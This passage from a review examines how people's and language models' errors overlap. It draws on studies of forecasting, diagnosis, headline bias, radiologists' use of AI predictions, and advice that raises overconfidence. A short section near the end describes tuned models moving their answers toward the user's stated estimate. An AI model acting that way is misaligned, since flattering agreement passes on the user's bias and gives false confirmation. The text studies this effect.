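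The model's errors overlapped only modestly with people's, but adding the model still helped little. Its mean squared error was 0.0285, against 0.0104 for people. Rescaling the human forecasts halved their error to 0.00524, and then adding the model's forecasts using Byun and Wilder's cautious rule reduced it by only another 3%, to 0.00510. Here the model's poor accuracy limited the gain more than the errors it shared with people did.

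### Test questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected questions from existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning about long texts and detection of deception. They recruited more than 420 people through Prolific, and three to five of them answered each question. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They left out one test on which the model was right 98% of the time.

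On the 952 questions in the final comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, the people's majority answer 49.9%, and an individual's answer 43.5%.

The model was wrong and the human majority was right on only 8.9% of questions. People could improve on the model's answer only in these cases, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have given at most 77.8% accuracy. If the model's errors had been independent of the majority's, the share of such questions would have been about 15.5%.

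Some of this overlap arises because some tests were harder than others for both people and the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, the majority was right 12.5% of the time and the model 19.3%. On Hidden Agenda, a test of detecting deception, the figures were 83.3% and 81.7%. If errors had been independent within each test, people would have been right where the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Differences in difficulty between the tests therefore account for roughly half of the fall from 15.5% to 8.9%. The rest could come from differences in difficulty within a test, mistakes in the answer keys, or ways of thinking that people and the model share.

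Xu and colleagues used confidence to choose between the people's answer and the model's. Both had reported their confidence, and the researchers adjusted these reports to match how often answers given with that confidence were right on a separate set of questions. One rule kept the model's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used the people's. Combining answers by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about four questions, to 69.3%.

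The rules failed mainly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The questions it was less confident about also tended to be ones that people could not answer either. On a selection of questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people without assistance were right 28.4% of the time, so handing all of these questions to people would have made the results worse.

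### Medical diagnoses

Doctors and models achieved much more together in a study of written medical cases. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases submitted by colleagues. The dataset contained 40,762 answers from physicians, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for the five most likely diagnoses in order.

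*Pooling* means combining separate answers by a fixed rule, and a *hybrid group* is a set of human and model answers pooled together. Zöller and colleagues first converted every diagnosis to a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease would match. They then gave one point to the first diagnosis in each answer, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how well the answer's source had done on a separate fifth of the cases. The diagnoses with the most points formed the group's list.

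This method can find a diagnosis that nobody ranked first. Suppose a patient has an inflamed heart lining. A physician ranks a blood clot in the lung first, one model ranks a heart attack first, and another ranks pneumonia first, but all three rank the correct diagnosis second. With equal weights, the correct diagnosis gets 1.5 points and each wrong one gets 1. If all three had ranked the blood clot first, it would have won by 3 points to 1.5.

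The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, an individual physician named the diagnosis. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. Hybrid groups of physicians and models did better than individuals of either kind and groups of only physicians or only models. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved results slightly when added to a group of physicians.

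Zöller and colleagues attribute this success to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, but the errors were not independent. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. If the errors had been independent, the two rates would have been about the same. The cases a model missed were harder for physicians too, but physicians and models still failed on different cases often enough for pooling to work.

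When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also tended to make different errors. When two models both ranked an incorrect diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a physician and a model did. This fits Kim and colleagues' results for pairs of models and suggests that a physician may be a better partner for a model than a second model of similar accuracy.

Groups of physicians gained the most from one another. Pooling the answers of five physicians reduced the share of cases they missed from 49% to 22%. Such a group named the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed, while the models listed it in only 17% to 32% of the cases the group missed.

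Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, which could count an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the top five. Physicians could submit just one diagnosis while the models had to give five, so pooling could fill empty places on a physician's list. But this cannot explain all of the improvement, because hybrid groups also did better when only the first diagnosis counted.

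The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases and underrepresented very common, straightforward ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what doctors could expect in practice.

The study was also not designed to test social biases that physicians and models might share, such as false beliefs about race and disease. The case authors supplied the correct answers and other medical professionals checked them, so the scoring could miss an error that these people shared with the physicians and models. The success of the hybrid groups therefore shows that many diagnostic errors differ between physicians and models, but not that errors from social biases do.

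### News headlines and ethnic bias

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested social bias directly. They used human answers from an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether news headlines were real, and gave the same headlines to 18 models. The headlines compared men with women, young people with old people, or White people with African Americans. Half were genuine. In the other half, the experimenters had swapped the groups, so that a report that men felt better off than women became a report that women felt better off than men.

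The bias measure compares how believable people and models found positive headlines about each group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People rated genuine positive headlines about White people 17 points higher than those about African Americans. For altered headlines, the gap was 9 points. All 18 models showed a gap in the same direction for genuine headlines, and it was statistically significant for 17 of them.

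The experimenters balanced the headlines so that favourable news about either group was equally likely to be genuine. Someone who expects White people to be better off may often be right about real statistics, but that expectation doesn't help in this task. The results show that people and models rely on the same expectation, which is an error here but might not be one elsewhere.

Other errors on the same headlines were less widely shared. People often gave similar ratings to a headline and its reverse, though the two could not both be true. They tended to believe both versions of headlines about age and to doubt both versions of headlines about ethnicity. The models were less prone to this inconsistency, and six did not show it at all.

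Individually, the models were more accurate than people, averaging 61% against 55%, but they were much more similar to each other. The average Q-statistic was 0.387 for pairs of people, 0.855 for pairs of models and 0.548 for hybrid groups.

The table shows the results for groups of eight. A simple average gives every member the same weight. The other method, an *ExpertiseTree*, can learn separate weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity from headlines with known correct answers. The researchers then tested the weights on other headlines. The last two columns show the difference in points between positive headlines about White people and about African Americans.

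| Group and pooling method | Accuracy | Bias, genuine headlines | Bias, altered headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, simple average | 61.1% | 17 | 11 |
| Models, simple average | 65.2% | 24 | 14 |
| Hybrid, simple average | 64.1% | 21 | 13 |
| People, weights by topic | 74.9% | 8 | 5 |
| Models, weights by topic | 70.1% | 14 | 7 |
| Hybrid, weights by topic | 77.7% | 5 | 5 |

In Abels and Lenaerts' figures for ethnicity and gender, averaging the answers of several models left the bias unchanged, although they warn that averaging can make it worse. On ethnicity, the biases of the 18 individual models average 24 and 14 points, exactly the same as the biases of the pooled groups. For altered headlines about gender, the models' average bias and the group's bias were both 11 points in favour of women. Only a minority of the individual models had a statistically significant bias, but the pooled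 answer did, because averaging reduced the noise and made the bias easier to detect. A person consulting several models would still have reason to worry about correlation neglect.

Adding models to a group of people increased the group's ethnic bias when each person and model had equal weight. The bias rose from 17 to 21 points for genuine headlines and from 11 to 13 for altered ones, while accuracy improved. When the researchers chose models with high scores on a general knowledge test, a simple average of people and models was even more accurate, at 67.8%, but its bias was 23 points for genuine headlines and 18 for altered ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that people and models were correcting each other's errors, and would have missed the increase in bias.

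Weighting members by topic reduced the bias even in groups that contained only people. This is possible because people vary, and if some are unbiased or biased in the opposite direction, the method can give them more weight on headlines about ethnicity. A group of models that nearly all lean the same way has fewer such members to favor. Hybrid groups benefited from both the variety among people and the accuracy of the models. With the stronger models, they reached 81.3% accuracy and a bias of 4 points for either kind of headline, which was no longer statistically significant.

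The pooling method therefore accounts for part of the improvement. No simple average was as accurate as the best single model, GPT-4o, which was right 72.1% of the time.

### Why the results differ

The overlap between people's and models' failures was very similar in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Zöller and colleagues, although people and models may seem to have failed on the same cases in the first study and on different ones in the second. The table gives the share of cases in each group, calculated from the percentages the two teams report. The first column assumes that the 8.9% in Xu and colleagues' results refers to the people's majority answer.

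| | Test questions: GPT-5-mini and a human majority | Diagnoses: most accurate model and one physician | Diagnoses: least accurate model and one physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41% | 41% | 31% |
| Only the model right | 28% | 25% | 15% |
| Only people right | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| Q-statistic | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The first two columns are almost the same. Q is also close to the 0.548 that Abels and Lenaerts found in their hybrid groups, although that average may include pairs of people and pairs of models. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the three teams studied different tasks and defined a correct answer differently. Even so, higher overlap cannot explain why Xu and colleagues gained so little. Their best possible combination would have added 9 points to the model's accuracy, and a perfect combination of one physician with the best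 diagnostic model would have added about 10.

One reason for the difference is the number of possible answers. With only two options, three independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach 65% accuracy by voting. If the jurors can choose from so many options that no two ever make the same mistake, any answer that two jurors give must be correct. Choosing the most common answer, or a random one of the three when they all differ, is then right 74% of the time. The medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so many different wrong diagnoses were possible. Many of the test questions offered only a few options.

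The pooling rules also used the answers differently. Xu and colleagues' rules selected one answer and discarded the other, so they depended on identifying the more trustworthy answer, and confidence was a poor guide to that. Zöller and colleagues didn't have to decide which source to trust, because they kept the whole ranked list from every source. A diagnosis that a physician ranked third could still be chosen if a model ranked it first.

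Expertise made a difference too. Pooling the diagnoses of five physicians raised the share of cases in which they listed the correct one from 51% to 78%, higher than for any single model. A majority vote among the online participants raised accuracy only from 43.5% to 49.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a physician group could list five diagnoses and the participants had to settle on one answer. But several of the tests contained questions that few people outside a particular field could answer, and pooling cannot produce knowledge that nobody in the group has. Specialists in those fields would probably have been right where the model was wrong on more than 8.9% of the questions.

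Learned weights can help a group make better use of its members, as they did for the headlines, but learning them requires correct answers, and the weights may not suit a new topic. Byun and Wilder tested whether weights transfer between topics in the survey experiments by fitting a combination of human and model forecasts to all topics except one, then using it on the remaining topic. Compared with a combination fitted to the topic itself, its error was about the same for experiments on framing but about six times as large for experiments on attitudes to immigration. These comparisons are rough because there were only 43 experiments in ten topics.

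Finally, the room for improvement depends on how accurate the model is. In the diagnostic study, the physician was right and the model wrong in 20% of cases with the weakest model and 10% with the strongest. Zöller and colleagues published an earlier version of the study, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, in June 2024, so all five models are now old. If a newer model missed only 10% of such cases and a physician still named the diagnosis in 30% of those, the physician could correct the model in just 3% of all cases. The actual share might be even lower, because the cases that a better model misses are likely to be harder for physicians too.

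## Experiments with people who see the model's advice

In the studies of diagnoses and news headlines, people and models answered separately, and a fixed rule set the weight of each answer in the hybrid group. A person who asks a chatbot for advice decides in each case how much weight to give it. She reads the advice before making her final decision, so the two judgments are no longer separate.

Researchers can measure how much weight a person gives a model's advice by asking for an estimate before and after she sees it. Suppose she first estimates that a repair will cost 100, then sees the model's estimate of 130 and changes hers to 110. Her estimate moved 10 of the 30 points toward the model's, so she gave the advice a weight of one third. If both initial estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 20, the best weight is one half, which lowers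 her mean squared error from 400 to 200. A weight of one fifth lowers it only to 272, so she would lose more than a third of the possible improvement even though the model shares none of her errors.

Advice can also change how carefully people examine a case. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, argued that employees check an AI's output less carefully as the AI improves, because they rarely find an error. Someone who barely looks at the case has little evidence of her own to combine with the model's.

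### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with *log-odds*, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia. A laboratory report raises her log-odds to 1, or a probability of 73%. She pastes the report into a chatbot, which also gives log-odds of 1. The chatbot had no evidence except the report, so she should stay at 73%. If she treats the chatbot's answer as a second piece of evidence, she adds the two numbers and gets log-odds of 2, or 88%. Over many such cases, she would be wrong 27% of the time instead of the 12% she expected.

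This is correlation neglect. If the model had relied on a separate test of the same strength, 88% would have been correct, and the model's answer may look the same in both cases. The doctor and the model both read the report correctly, and the only error is in her confidence. If she starts treatment above 80% and orders another test below it, double-counting the report makes her skip a test that the patient needed.

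### An experiment with radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used predictions from an AI program. The radiologists diagnosed patients from a set of 324 past cases. They always saw the chest X-ray, and depending on the condition they also saw the patient's clinical history, the program's predictions, both or neither. The program, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 labelled X-rays. It used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each abnormality.

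In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In another, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the predictions and then with them. The researchers could therefore compare each radiologist's judgments of the same case with and without the predictions.

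The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In 85% of random pairs of one patient with an abnormality and one without, it gave the patient with the abnormality a higher probability of having it. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the program's would have raised this to 88%, so the radiologists had a little to add.

When the radiologists saw the program's predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the program's fell by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

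The average combines gains and losses. The program's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the program was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure about a case, and reduced it for those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave too little weight to the program's evidence, an estimated 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own log-odds. A correct calculation would give both a weight of 1. They also treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A statistical model in which radiologists make both mistakes fitted their answers much better than models in which they allow for the shared evidence.

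An uncertain prediction can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a probability of 30%, and the program also gives 30%. Because the program relied on the same shadow, the correct estimate is still 30%. But 30% is well above the 10% rate among all patients, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will raise her estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 40%. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists also reported higher probabilities with its help than without it, although using the predictions correctly would have lowered their estimates on average.

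Giving the program too little weight could not have caused this harm by itself, because the radiologists' assessments would still have improved, only by less than they could have. The losses from uncertain predictions are therefore the best evidence that the radiologists counted the information in the X-ray twice.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the average assessment of five experienced chest radiologists. The results held under several other definitions, but these also relied on radiologists' judgments, which can hide errors that the whole profession makes. The results therefore concern how people use overlapping evidence, and don't show whether the program reinforced a bias it shared with radiologists.

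Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two mistakes, most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions.

People can also misuse advice without double-counting information. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Moehring about a second experiment, in which fact-checkers saw a program's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the program even when its confidence was 95%, and they did worse than the program alone on statements where its confidence was very high. Moehring said this was mainly because they overrated their own information.

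### New information against misuse

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse when double-counting does more harm than the advice does good. They show that the improvement from advice is the difference between two quantities:

improvement = value of the new information − penalty for misuse

The first quantity is how much the person's expected error would fall if she used the advice perfectly. The second, the penalty, is how much her imperfect use of the advice adds back to that error. If the penalty is larger than the reduction, she would do better without the advice.

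To calculate both, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of small clues about the truth, each equally informative. The person and the model each have some of the clues, and each gives the average of its clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both averages are, but wrongly believes that the two share no clues.

*Precision* is one divided by the variance of the noise, so more clues mean higher precision. If τ_0 is the precision of general background knowledge, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the model's, then the mean squared error of a person who takes the advice is

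1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if no clues overlapped. The second is the error that the overlap adds, both because the repeated clues give her no new information and because she counts them twice.

The table applies the formula to a person whose own clues are as precise as the background knowledge. The middle columns assume the model is as precise as she is, and give each quantity as a percentage of the error she would have alone. The last column shows how precise the model must be, relative to her, for the two together to do better than either alone.

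| Overlap | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Improvement | Complementarity if the model's precision is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 22.2% | below 2.56 times hers |
| 67% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 0.67 to 1.11 times hers |
| 80% | 5.3% | 7.5% | −2.2% | never |

Each row illustrates one of three regimes. With an overlap below one half, advice always helps the person, and the pair achieves complementarity until the model becomes so good that she would do better to adopt its answers unchanged. With an intermediate overlap, advice from a weak model harms her because she already has most of its clues and counts them twice. A somewhat better model gives her enough new clues to outweigh the double counting, but only a narrow range of precision allows complementarity. With a high overlap, no level of precision allows it, and the decision should go to whichever of the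 two is more precise. The high regime begins at an overlap of 75% in this example, and at a higher overlap for people with better information of their own.

Advice could never harm a person who combined the clues correctly, however much her clues overlapped with the model's. The limit in the last row therefore comes from the person's mistake about the model's evidence and would disappear if she knew which clues she and the model shared.

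Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays about the same from one generation of models to the next if each draws a larger random sample from the same pool, such as text on the web. The model then gains new and redundant clues in fixed proportions. If this is right, a more capable chatbot won't necessarily give more independent advice. But developers don't choose training data at random, and a model given new sources, such as a patient's scans, could have less overlap.

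The framework leaves out two things that matter for advice from human-trained models. Its clues contain noise but no bias, so it doesn't cover a wording or an anchor that pushes the person and the model in the same direction. It also assumes that the person gives the model's answer all the weight its precision justifies. The radiologists gave the program's evidence about a quarter of that weight, which wasted new information but also limited the damage from double-counting.

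### The experiments taken together

In most experiments, advice has helped people more than it helped the radiologists. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the preprint of the meta-analysis that found augmentation but no complementarity. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI than language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone.

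People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one team studied using the same experimental design and an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
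| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The gain on the bird pictures would hardly have been possible if the AI had failed on the same pictures as people. The result for hotel reviews is harder to interpret, because people and the AI may have mistaken the same fake reviews for real ones, or people may have rejected correct advice. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, in which people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

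Their pattern could also arise without any such skill. Suppose people always give the AI's advice a weight of one fifth, and the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the person's standard deviation is 10 and the AI's is 20, the advice lowers the person's mean squared error from 100 to 80, which is complementarity. If the standard deviations are swapped, the person's error falls from 400 to 260, still far above the AI's 100. A person who always moves a little towards the advice would thus do better than either alone when she is the better judge, and fall between the two when the AI is.

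The type of task also mattered. Combinations fell short by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between given options. They came out ahead by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

*AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, again found augmentation without complementarity, in an almost entirely new set of experiments. Augmentation and complementarity were both higher when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that overlap limits the benefit, since partners who do different things have fewer chances to make the same mistake. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no clear difference in their earlier meta-analysis. But experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may also differ from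 the others in other ways, and the team treats these comparisons as exploratory.

### Does advice pass on a bias?

These averages don't show how advice affects a particular human bias. An experimenter could test this by giving people the disease problem in one of its two wordings, with or without advice from a model that had read the same wording, and checking whether the advice changed the gap in answers between the two wordings.

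The biases that Zhang and Ma measured lead to different predictions for different models. If people give advice a weight of 30%, advice from Qwen 2.5 Max would increase their framing shift on the disease problem from 0.99 to about 1.5 and reduce their anchoring gap on the number of African countries from 22 to about 15. Advice in words could help more than these averages suggest. An explanation that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome might remove the framing effect completely, even for a person who would have given the model's recommendation little weight.

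In an experiment on anchoring, the model's advice can itself become an anchor. Someone who stays close to the model's number may be anchored on it or may sensibly trust it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment with an AI that made predictions about students, dealt with this by including cases in which the AI was wrong and the participants knew enough to correct it, so that staying close to its prediction was a mistake.

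Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, but they studied overconfidence rather than framing, anchoring or stereotyping. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. People answered 66% of them correctly and on average gave themselves a 70% chance of being right, so they were overconfident by 4 percentage points. All five language models shared this bias and were much more overconfident than people, even though the better ones were about as accurate.

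In a second experiment, people answered a question, stated their confidence, and then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Some also saw how confident the model was. A control group could revise their answers without seeing advice, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering.

Advice raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence roughly doubled (up 4.2 points) when they saw only the model's answer, and nearly tripled (up 7.6 points) when they also saw the model's confidence. This advice helps someone who only has to pick an answer, but Sun and colleagues show with an economic model that someone who decides how much money to stake on the answer might lose more through overconfidence than she gains in accuracy.

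Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. When they saw the model's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1 points. People who had been more confident at the start hardly reacted. When the model was only 80% to 90% confident, its advice made people more overconfident but not more accurate.

People and models were unsure about different questions. The correlation between their average confidence on a question was only 0.082, so an unsure person usually received an answer of about average quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the two had been unsure about the same questions, unsure people would have gained less accuracy from the advice and still have become much more overconfident. The advice improved accuracy because people and models struggled with different questions, but it worsened people's overconfidence, a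 bias the models shared.

The models are from 2024, and later ones may judge their own accuracy better. It is also unclear how much of people's extra confidence was adopted from the model and how much came from treating agreement with it as confirmation.

### Medical questions and the wording of advice

The way a model presents its advice might also introduce a bias. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people who reported medical training or experience to answer questions from the American medical licensing examination. After answering, they read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, which is augmentation but not complementarity, because the models were right in 65% of these trials.

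On average across models, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. In one example, a patient had earwax but said that he heard well. A participant who had been right changed her answer after reading in the analysis that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as a case of loss aversion, because the text drew attention to a possible harm. They link other changes to anchoring on a phrase that the model had emphasised.

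The most common explanation, in 58.9% of the cases the researchers classified, was that the participant had trusted the AI as an authority. The researchers call this authority bias, but it is usually sensible to follow an adviser that is right more often than you are. The explanations are also weak evidence of what caused the changes, because participants gave them after learning the correct answer.

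Participants in the experiment sometimes switched to the correct answer after both their first answer and the model's were wrong. This happened in 32 trials, or 17.4% of those in which both were initially wrong. The model's reasons may have helped even though its conclusion was wrong, as Hemmer and colleagues imagined for the radiologist and the tumour. But there was no control group, so some participants may simply have thought again or made a lucky guess.

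### Advice that pushes either way

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* describes a study that varied the content of the advice. Participants chose with no advice, with advice labelled as ChatGPT's, or with advice labelled as an expert's. In one task they chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, where people are often impatient. AI advice to wait made them more willing to wait, while AI advice to take the money at once had no effect. Advice labelled as an expert's influenced them in both directions. AI advice to wait would therefore reduce a human bias where impatience is a mistake.

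Another task concerned gender stereotypes about surgeons. Without advice, participants chose a female surgeon more often than a male one, so there was no usual stereotype for advice to correct. In a version of the trolley problem where pulling a switch kills one person to save several, participants leaned neither way without advice and followed the advice when they had it. In the version that involves pushing someone off a bridge, advice made no difference.

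The researchers decided what the advice would recommend, so the results show that advice can move people towards a bias or away from it, but not which way a model would move them if it answered the questions freely.

### Biases that outlast the advice

Repeated advice from a model can change a person's own judgment. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute gave people a simulated medical classification task and advice from an AI that made a systematic error. In three experiments, people followed the advice and made the same error, and they kept making it when they later worked without the AI.

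In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot studied an AI that had learned its bias from people. In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further towards sad, and other people who interacted with it came to lean further too. Across experiments with a total of 1,401 participants, interacting with AI amplified biases more than interacting with other people did.

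Here the algorithm's bias was in the same direction as people's but larger, as with the models' overconfidence. An algorithm with a weaker bias than its users might have had the opposite effect. Both papers suggest that the overlap between people's errors and a model's can grow with use, because a person who adopts the model's errors will be less able to notice them later.

People may be able to protect themselves to some extent from an AI's bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people acquired less of the bias when they were warned. One of its experiments compared people who learned what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, people who learned what percentage were right, and people who learned neither. The first two groups received equivalent information, so comparing them tests the effect of framing.

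### Models that adopt the user's view

People also influence the model. Users often reveal what they think when they ask a question, and tuned models tend to agree with them, as Gupta and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment with misleading cues.

When a model moves its answer toward the user's estimate, their errors become correlated even if they were independent before the conversation. Suppose a person and a model have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20. She tells the model her estimate, and it replies with a number halfway between hers and the one it would otherwise have given. The reply's error has a correlation of 0.71 with hers. If she averages the reply with her estimate, thinking that she is giving her estimate and the model's equal weight, hers counts for three quarters of the result. Her mean squared error is 250, but it would have been 200 if she hadn't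 told the model her estimate.

She will probably also feel more certain than she should. The reply is only half as far from her estimate as the model's own answer would have been, and she could naturally take that closeness as confirmation. If the model repeated her estimate, they would agree perfectly, but her error would still be 400.

Her bias carries over into the model's reply in the same way. If she overestimates by 10 on average and the model is unbiased, averaging her estimate with the model's independent answer would reduce her bias to 5, but averaging it with the halfway reply would reduce it only to 7.5. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advice, warns that an adviser designed to cater to people's preferences could create an echo chamber and lead to confirmation bias.

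This kind of correlation can arise even if the model didn't learn human errors in pretraining. A model that shares no biases with people could still repeat a user's mistake if its developers had rewarded it for agreeing with users. Studies in which people and models answer separately don't capture this effect, so they can underestimate how much the errors overlap when people state their view before asking for advice.

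## Attempts to make the model's errors differ from the person's

Someone who wants a more independent second opinion from a model can change the prompt, the model's training, or how people receive the advice. Any of these changes might reduce the overlap in errors without improving the final decision, so both the overlap and the quality of the decision matter.

### Asking the model to differ

Byun and Wilder tested whether prompts could lower the error correlations they had found between people and models. In one prompt, which they call contrarian, they asked the model for an unreasonable forecast that went against typical forecasters. In another, they gave the model a summary of human forecasts and asked it to estimate their error and overshoot in the other direction. For example, if people say 50% and the model estimates the true probability at 60%, it should answer 70%, so that the two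 forecasts average 60%.

Other prompts told the model to reason differently from its own first attempt or from a human explanation. Others told it not to look at the background information. The combined error in the table is the error of Byun and Wilder's cautious rule. For comparison, the rescaled human forecasts alone had errors of 0.154 on ForecastBench and 0.00524 on the survey experiments.

| Prompt | ForecastBench: correlation | ForecastBench: combined error | Surveys: correlation | Surveys: model's own error | Surveys: combined error |
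|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Correct the human forecasts | 0.995 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | 0.153 | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |
| Differ from own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.0185 | 0.00519 |
| Differ from human reasoning | 0.985 | 0.154 | – | – | – |
| Ignore background | 0.967 | 0.154 | – | – | – |

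On ForecastBench, the two prompts that showed the model what people thought made its errors more like theirs. When the model was asked to correct the human forecasts, its error was 0.506, close to the human error of 0.514, so it probably stayed near the forecasts it was shown. A person who tells a model her view, hoping to be challenged, may get a similar view back.

The contrarian prompt roughly halved the correlation between the model's errors and the person's on ForecastBench, but hardly changed the combined error. The survey experiments are a better test because the ForecastBench dataset has unexplained errors. In the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt made the correlation negative, the only time this happened in 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. The combined error fell even though the prompt made the model less accurate.

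A less accurate model can be a better complement because the person can move only part of the way towards its estimate. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the model's 20, with a correlation of 0.2. The best weighted average has a mean squared error of 91, against 100 for the person alone. If a new prompt raises the model's standard deviation to 22 but changes the correlation to −0.3, the best average has a mean squared error of 62. When the person's estimate is too high, the model's now tends to be too low, so a small move towards it usually reduces the person's error. The best weight on the model is only 23%, which limits the effect of its larger errors.

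The real gain was much smaller. The contrarian forecasts reduced the error of the rescaled human forecasts by about 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary ones. With only 43 experiments, the difference between the prompts could be due to chance.

Making the model more accurate didn't improve the combined forecast either. When a prompt required the model to differ from its own first reasoning, its error on the survey experiments fell by about a third, but the combined error was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt. Perhaps the model's forecasts only became less extreme. That would lower its own error without adding any new information to the combination, because the combining rule can already shrink the model's forecasts by giving them a small weight.

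The contrarian prompt makes the model's forecast a poor one to follow outright, since its error was more than three times that of the original human forecasts. Byun and Wilder combined the forecasts with a formula, so their results don't show how people would use such advice. People might ignore an answer they know is deliberately unreasonable, or trust it too much if they don't know.

### Removing an anchor

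A prompt can also target a particular bias, for example by telling the model to ignore an irrelevant number. To follow this instruction, the model would have to correct for the number's influence without a measure of that influence. Suppose the model would estimate 35 without the number and 45 with it. If the instruction lowers the estimate by 5, half of the effect remains. If it lowers the estimate by 20, the model errs in the opposite direction.

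A test of a prompt meant to reduce anchoring needs both a low and a high anchor. With only a high anchor, a prompt that just makes the model give lower numbers would appear to work. If anchoring has weakened, the gap between the model's estimates with the low and high anchors will shrink.

It is safer to leave the number out, and to start a new conversation if it has already come up, because the model also processes earlier messages. But this can withhold useful information. The asking price of a house is an anchor, but it is also some evidence of what the house is worth. A buyer could ask for one estimate without the price and another with it, then decide whether the price justifies the difference.

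### Asking under both wordings

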